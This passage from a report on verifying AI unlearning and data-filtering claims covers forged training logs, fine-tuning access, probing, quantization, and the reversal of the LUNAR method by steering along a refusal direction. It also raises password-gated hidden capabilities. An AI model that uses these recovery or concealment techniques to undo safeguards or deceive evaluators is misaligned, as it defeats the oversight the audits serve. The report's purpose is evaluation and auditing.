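They compare training to building a Lego castle with bricks borrowed from friends. Two friends lend identical bricks, and one of them wants a brick back. The builder could return an unused brick from the other friend and leave the castle alone. Nobody could tell from the castle whose brick is in it. In the same way, two different sets of training data can lead to the same weights.

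The argument rests on how training works. At each step the program takes a small batch of *b* examples and adjusts the weights by the average of the changes that the examples call for:

w_next = w − η · (1/*b*) · Σ ∇loss(w, xᵢ)

where η sets the size of the step. Only the average matters, so a different batch with almost the same average leads to almost the same weights. A developer who had trained on the brelzine pages could search for substitute batches that leave them out and write a false training log ending in exactly the same model. Thudi and colleagues call this *forging*.

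They tested the forgery on a small network that recognises handwritten digits. With batches of 1,000 images, the weights recomputed from a substitute batch differed from the recorded ones by only about one millionth. They also prove that forgeries exist for any tolerance above zero if the developer can make the batches large enough and keep collecting data. They conclude that neither the final weights nor a log of the steps leading to them can establish unlearning, so someone has to audit the procedure as the developer carries it out.

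This argument casts more doubt on claims about a model's history, such as "we never trained on these pages", than on claims about what the model knows now. If a model reliably gives brelzine's catalogue number without help, the number is in its weights, whatever the log contains.

Later researchers found forging harder than the digit experiment suggests. In *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice*, Suliman, Halimi and colleagues (2024) repeated honest training steps to measure the small differences that hardware and software cause on their own. Existing forgeries left errors often several orders of magnitude larger, so a verifier who recomputed the steps would catch them. *The Measure of Deception* (2025) proves, under an assumption about the data, that a randomly drawn example is extremely unlikely to work as a forgery, so a forger would almost certainly have to engineer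 one. This is compatible with the proof by Thudi and colleagues, who let the batches grow without limit.

*zkUnlearner* (2025) offers a more direct remedy using a *zero-knowledge proof*, a cryptographic proof that reveals nothing except that a statement is true. A developer could use one to prove that it had carried out a particular unlearning procedure, and the design includes defences against the known kinds of forging.

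These remedies need the developer's training log or cooperation, and a customer with only API access has neither. Proof that the developer ran a procedure also does not show that the procedure works. A developer could prove that it had run gradient ascent on the brelzine pages, but in Deeb and Roger's tests, most facts from pretraining survived gradient ascent.

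## What access do outsiders have, and what would more access add?

In December 2026, anyone with an account can question most of the leading closed models, but outsiders can fine-tune very few of them. The newest models are the hardest to access. Government institutes and some approved users get more access than ordinary customers, but mostly to versions with fewer filters. Testing a model's weights or activations would rule out many other explanations, innocent or not, for its failure to answer, but it still wouldn't prove that the knowledge was removed.

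### Which models a customer can still train

OpenAI is closing its fine-tuning service in stages. On 7 May 2026 it closed the service to organisations that had never used it, and on 2 July to those that had not queried a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days. The remaining customers can start jobs until 6 January 2027. Their fine-tuned models will remain available until OpenAI retires the base models. It will retire GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on 14 January 2027, so a tester who starts fine-tuning either one on 6 January will have at most eight days to test the resulting model.

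The choice of models for fine-tuning had already narrowed by spring 2026, when OpenAI's public list included none from the GPT-5 family. A customer complained in the forum thread *OpenAI is winding down the fine-tuning API and platform* that only GPT-4.1 variants and o4-mini were left. OpenAI's *Deprecations* lists an October shutdown for the fine-tuned versions of o4-mini and the smallest GPT-4.1 model.

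Microsoft sells OpenAI's models through its cloud and is keeping some of them trainable for longer. According to a schedule Microsoft had published by June 2026, existing customers can train GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini until at least April 2027 and use the resulting models until October 2027. Everyone else lost the ability to train them when the base models retired in October 2026. In May, Microsoft (2026) also announced "gated" general availability of one kind of fine-tuning for GPT-5, so some outsiders can train a somewhat newer model with Microsoft's approval.

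Google is moving in the other direction, at least for its smaller models. Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes* (2026) show that fine-tuning became generally available for three Gemini 3 models in October and for Gemini 3.8 Flash on 20 November. The entries for the four Gemini 4 models released that autumn list many features, but not fine-tuning. It may come later, as it did for Gemini 3.5 Flash, which had been out for five months before its fine-tuning became generally available.

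| Host | Closed text models that customers can train | Who can start a job |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4.1 variants | Existing active customers, until 6 January 2027 |
| Microsoft | GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o4-mini; GPT-5 with restrictions | Existing customers, until at least April 2027; selected customers for GPT-5 |
| Google | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, 3.5 Flash, 3.5 Flash-Lite, 3.8 Flash | Google Cloud customers |
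| Amazon | Amazon's Nova models, Claude 3 Haiku | AWS customers |

The Amazon row comes from AWS's *Customize a model with fine-tuning in Amazon Bedrock*, as it stood in July 2026. The only Claude model that page lists is Claude 3 Haiku, a small model from March 2024.

Outsiders therefore can't use these services to run a relearning test on the Claude models that Anthropic has made claims about, for example to check whether Opus 4.7 has a suppressed cyber skill. OpenAI's statement in the GPT-4o system card about filtering out weapons-related material is easier to test, because existing Microsoft customers can still train that model. After October 2027, outsiders will probably have no trained copy of GPT-4o to check the statement against.

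Testing an older model from the same company is a poor substitute for testing the model the claim is about, just as testing gpt-oss is a poor substitute for testing GPT-4o. Even if Gemini 3.8 Flash lacked brelzine's catalogue number, Gemini 4 could have learned it from a newer or larger training set.

### What a hosted job can and cannot copy

For the models that Google does let customers fine-tune, Google Cloud's *Tune Gemini models by using supervised fine-tuning* lists three settings: the number of passes through the data, the size of the added set of weights, and a multiplier on the recommended learning rate. The service can also save a copy of the model after each pass. With these controls, a customer could imitate Deeb and Roger's search through six learning rates with a check after every pass, but couldn't zero a damaged layer or choose which layers to train.

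Google Cloud also offers *reinforcement fine-tuning*, which could be useful for a removal test. The customer supplies questions and a way of scoring answers. The model produces several answers to each question, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. One available scoring rule is an exact match with a stored answer, so the tester can reward a correct catalogue number without including it in a training text.

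The reward still passes information to the model, and with an easy question it passes too much. A model that knows nothing about brelzine will sometimes hit 84 °C by luck, and training would then reinforce the guess. An eight-digit catalogue number doesn't have this problem. In 100,000 random guesses, the chance of hitting it even once is

1 − (1 − 10⁻⁸)^100,000 ≈ 0.1%

If the model learns to give the number, the number was almost certainly in the weights beforehand. The scoring has to be all-or-nothing, because partial credit for each correct digit could teach the number to a model that never knew it. The method also doesn't work on a model that never produces the answer, because there is nothing to reward.

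### Versions for institutes and approved users

Developers give some testers access that they don't sell. The UK AI Security Institute received early versions of Opus 5, and SecureBio received a variant of GPT-6.2 Astra without its biological safeguards. If a version without safeguards still can't answer a question, testers can rule out an outer filter as the cause. The drawback of an early version is that the developer may keep training it before release.

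Companies have also set up programmes for verified users, mostly in cybersecurity. Google Cloud offers special versions of several Gemini 4 models for defensive security work, only to customers it has approved through its Fairwind Program. Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program, which Google Cloud offers as a preview, covers Claude Opus 4.7, Opus 4.8, Sonnet 5 and Opus 5. These include both models for which this report examines Anthropic's descriptions of cyber skill or training. An approved organisation could therefore measure those two models' cyber skill with less interference from the filters than an ordinary customer.

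Comparing the ordinary and special versions of a model can show how much skill the safeguards hide, but not how the model would have scored if the developer hadn't tried to reduce that skill. The comparison also doesn't cleanly isolate the effect of the filters, because the developer may have trained the two versions differently.

None of these programmes, as described, includes the weights or the right to train the model. They improve a test of removal only by letting outsiders question the model better.

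### What the European Commission can demand

The European Commission has legal powers that no customer or invited tester has. They come from the EU's AI Act, which applies to general-purpose models sold in the EU. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce these powers with fines.

Under Article 91, the Commission may request the technical documentation that providers of closed general-purpose models have to keep. Annex XI requires this to include the type and origin of the training data, the number of data points, and the methods of curation, and it names filtering as an example of these methods. This is much more detail than any of the developers' public statements about filtering contain.

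Article 92 lets the Commission evaluate the model itself, either to investigate systemic risks or when the documents are not enough to judge whether the provider complies with the Act. The Commission can appoint independent experts to do this, and it may request access "through APIs or further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". The article doesn't mention weights. The phrase about technical means seems broad enough to cover fine-tuning or inspection on the provider's own servers, but a provider could well dispute that.

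Under Article 101, the Commission can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for refusing access or for supplying incorrect, incomplete or misleading information in response to a request. A vague removal claim that turns out to be wrong costs the developer little if it appears only in a model card, but could lead to a large fine if the developer makes it in a reply to the Commission.

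The Commission would normally use these powers to examine a removal claim only if a provider relied on it, for instance as a way of reducing a systemic risk, because the Act does not require anyone to remove hazardous knowledge. The Act also protects trade secrets, so the public might never see the evidence.

### Reading and altering the activations

Someone who can see a model's activations can look for facts that the model doesn't state. The usual tool is a *probe*, a small classifier that takes activations as input. For the catalogue of 785 dyes, a tester could feed the model statements that pair each dye with its real catalogue number or a false one, and record the activations. The tester would then train the probe on 628 of the dyes to tell true statements from false ones, and test it on the other 157.

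If the probe does clearly better than chance on the held-out dyes, the weights contain information about their numbers, since nothing else could distinguish a real eight-digit number from an invented one. A failed probe is weaker evidence that they don't, because the model may store the numbers in a form that a small classifier can't pick up, or may retrieve them only when asked in a certain way.

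A tester who can also change the activations while the model runs can try to undo whatever blocks the answer. Łucki and colleagues restored an unlearned model's biology score this way. Like probing, this method leaves the weights unchanged, so it avoids a problem with every fine-tuning test: it is hard to tell whether the model recovered the knowledge or learned it from the new training.

### Tampering as a way to predict what prompts will do

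*Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (Che, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested whether lost knowledge could be recovered from open models that had been through various unlearning methods. It compared five attacks that change only the input with six that change the activations or weights. Fine-tuning undid the leading unlearning methods within 16 steps.

The paper's other main result, which matters more for closed models, is that the success of tampering attacks on a model predicted how well input attacks left out of the comparison would work, and tended to overestimate it. A tester with the weights could therefore make a cautious estimate of what a clever prompt might bring out before anyone has found that prompt. This partly addresses the problem that prompting covers only the prompts somebody has tried.

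However, this pattern was observed in one collection of models, none of which was built to deceive a tester. A password gate, which the theorems on black-box testing allow for, would break the pattern if it withstood tampering but the right prompt still unlocked the hazardous knowledge.

### Rounding the weights

Outsiders with access to the weights can also compress them. Companies and hobbyists often store each weight in 4 bits to save memory, which means rounding it to one of 16 values. Compression is an attractive test of removal because rounding adds no information. In Deeb and Roger's terms, if the weights contain no information about the answer to a question, the rounded weights contain none either. Any fact that comes back after rounding must therefore have still been in the original weights.

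Sadhu, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Forgetting That Sticks*, argue that unlearning often fails this test for a simple reason. Most methods spread a small change over all the weights. If a method may raise the model's error on other text by no more than ε, then the typical change to each of *d* weights is at most about

√(2ε / (*d* · F))

where F measures how sensitive the error is to a single weight. For a version of Llama 3 with 8 billion weights, ε = 0.02 and F around 1, this gives about 0.0000022. The narrowest step between neighbouring 4-bit values is about 0.00084, or 380 times as wide. The change should disappear in the rounding, and the knowledge should come back.

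The measured effect is much smaller. Sadhu and colleagues tested six existing methods on a Llama and a Qwen model with the three parts of WMDP. Compression raised the score in 21 of the 36 combinations, but by five points or more in only four. The abstract gives the largest recovery for gradient-based methods as 5 points and the text gives 6 to 7, while the full results include a 13-point rise for a method of another kind.

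The most prominent example is doubtful. After gradient ascent, compression raised Llama's biology score from 26% to 31%, but both scores are close to chance (25%). The model's MMLU score had fallen from 60.3% to 23.5%, so it could barely answer multiple-choice questions on any subject. A Qwen model is a better example. Compression raised its cyber score from 33.3% to 44.3%, compared with 53.7% before unlearning. Measured as accuracy above chance, that is a rise from 29% to 67% of the original level. Its MMLU score was 71.5%, close to the original 74.1%.

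A weight near the boundary between two rounded values can cross it even if it moves very little, which may explain why recovery is so uneven. If weights lie at random places between boundaries, a change 1/380 as wide as a step pushes roughly one weight in 380 across, or about 21 million of the 8 billion, and each of those moves by a full step. On average the change survives, but with a lot of noise added. Rounding would then disturb the unlearning rather than cancel it, and the removed knowledge might or might not return.

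A tester with the weights should try compression, since it takes little compute and a clear rise in the score is hard to explain unless the knowledge remained. Passing is only weak evidence that the knowledge is gone. Sadhu and colleagues designed MANSU to make changes large enough to survive rounding, and its biology score on Llama did fall further, from 43% to 39%, but this is still 14 points above chance.

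A customer of a closed model can't run this test. The host may already have compressed the model, so the customer could be testing the compressed version without knowing it.

### LUNAR, which passed its inspection

An unlearning method called LUNAR shows how a model can pass tests of its internals and still hold the knowledge. LUNAR changes a single table of weights in one layer, training it to redirect the activations for unwanted questions towards the region where the model says it doesn't know. In its developers' tests, LUNAR withstood several attacks that require access to the model's internals: skipping the altered layer, pushing the activations back the other way, compressing the weights, and trying to read the model's developing answer from its intermediate layers.

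In 2026 a researcher reversed the unlearning in two ways, on a 7-billion-weight Llama 2 that had unlearned a set of invented legal contracts. The first was reinforcement fine-tuning, which rewarded answers worded closely enough to the correct ones. Before this training, the model answered about 5% of the questions correctly on a single try, and about 30% at least once in 16 tries. If every question had had the same 5% chance on each try, the model would have answered 56% at least once, so its correct answers were concentrated in some of the questions. After five passes of training, it answered 60% correctly on the first try. The training had mostly changed layers before the one that unlearning had altered, and these changes bypassed that layer's effect.

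Since the reward depended on the correct answers, part of that 60% could be new learning, and the experiment had no reference model to show how much. The second attack is free of this doubt because it involved no training. For each of the 32 layers, the researcher calculated

r = average activation on refused questions − average activation on answered questions

This difference was by far the largest at layer 22, which LUNAR had altered. Weakening the activations along r at that layer brought the share of correct answers to 45%. The researcher did this without the original model or any prior knowledge of where the change was. With the original weights as well, the researcher could identify the altered direction exactly and recover every answer.

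LUNAR had tried something similar without success. The strength of the correction may explain the difference. At about half strength, the model gave correct answers. At higher strengths it produced garbage, and at lower ones it gave believable but wrong answers. A tester who had tried only a few other strengths would have reported that the contracts were gone.

The contracts were synthetic and LUNAR had altered only one layer, so real knowledge could be harder to recover after a more elaborate version of the method. But the result shows that a model can pass a whole set of tests on its internals and fail the next one. With the weights, a tester can run many more tests but still has no clear point at which to stop.

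A different kind of inspection would have raised the alarm. Sadhu and colleagues look for the *circuit* behind a set of answers, meaning the connections in the network that contribute most to them. With s(*e*) for the contribution of connection *e*, they calculate how much the circuit has changed:

D = Σ |s_before(*e*) − s_after(*e*)| / Σ |s_before(*e*)|

A value near 0 means the circuit is intact. LUNAR scored between 0.03 and 0.05 on Llama because it works outside the circuit. In this experiment, LUNAR also lowered the biology score only from 76.3% to 62.1%.

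A low D is a good warning sign, but a high D is poor evidence of removal. MANSU scored 1.14 on biology, yet its model still answered 43% of the questions. Another method scored 1.43, but it wrecked the model's general ability along with its knowledge of biology. Calculating D also requires the model from before unlearning, so anyone given only the final weights can't do it.

### Between the API and the weights

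Developers have good reasons not to share the weights of their best models, since anyone who has them can copy the model and remove its safeguards. Some kinds of access narrower than full weights would still let outsiders test more than an API does, and which kind would help depends on what the developer has claimed.

| Access | Claim it suits best | What it would leave open |
|---|---|---|
| A matching reference model, on the same service | "We reduced this knowledge or skill" | Whether the developer really trained the reference without the material |
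| Training that the tester controls, on the developer's servers | "The model no longer holds this" | Knowledge that resists every method the tester tries |
| Audited or cryptographically attested training records | "We never trained on this" | Whether the model learned or inferred the same facts from other text |

A matching reference model would supply the missing curve in a relearning test. If the developer offered it through the same service, with the same filters and training settings, most distortions by the host would affect both models and largely cancel out. The tester would still have to trust the developer's account of how it made the reference. If both models had secretly been trained on the brelzine pages, they would relearn at the same speed and the tester would wrongly conclude that neither had. Arbitrary facts offer a partial check, because a model that gives any of the catalogue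 numbers is clearly not a valid reference. A second full training run is expensive, so a pair of smaller models is more realistic. Comparing them would show how well the filter works in general but provide less evidence about the model on sale.

If testers could run their own training code on the developer's servers, they could choose the layers and learning rates and read or alter activations without the weights leaving those servers. This would remove the problems of discarded examples, hidden safety data and fixed settings, and would allow nearly every test described in this section. Letting only scores leave the servers would reduce the risk of theft, because the answers to 157 four-option questions take up only 314 bits, while the weights of even a 7-billion-weight model, at 16 bits each, take up 112 billion bits.

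The tester would have to establish that the copy on the test server is the model that customers use. The developer could publish a *cryptographic hash* of the weights, a short fingerprint that changes if any weight does, and an auditor could compare it with the hash of the weights in the production system. Without an auditor, the tester could at least send the same prompts to the test copy and the production model and compare the token probabilities, if the API returns them. This would reveal a crude substitution, but not a gate that none of the test prompts triggers.

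With training records, an auditor could check whether a page was filtered out, which no test of the finished model can establish. The auditor could search the training text for brelzine and its catalogue number. The search would have to allow for differences in spelling and punctuation, because these hid most of the copied passages when Liu and colleagues searched for novels. If the search found the data sheet, a claim to have filtered out every such page would be false, regardless of how the model answered questions about brelzine.

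A search of training records that finds no hazardous material is convincing only if the records are real. A developer could publish a hash of its training data before the run starts, so that it can't later swap the files undetected. The hash wouldn't show that the finished weights came from that data. To check that, an auditor would have to recompute a random selection of the training steps or rely on a cryptographic proof of the whole procedure, which may be too expensive for a very large model. To check Anthropic's statement about how it trained Opus 5, the auditor would also have to decide which exercises count as cybersecurity.
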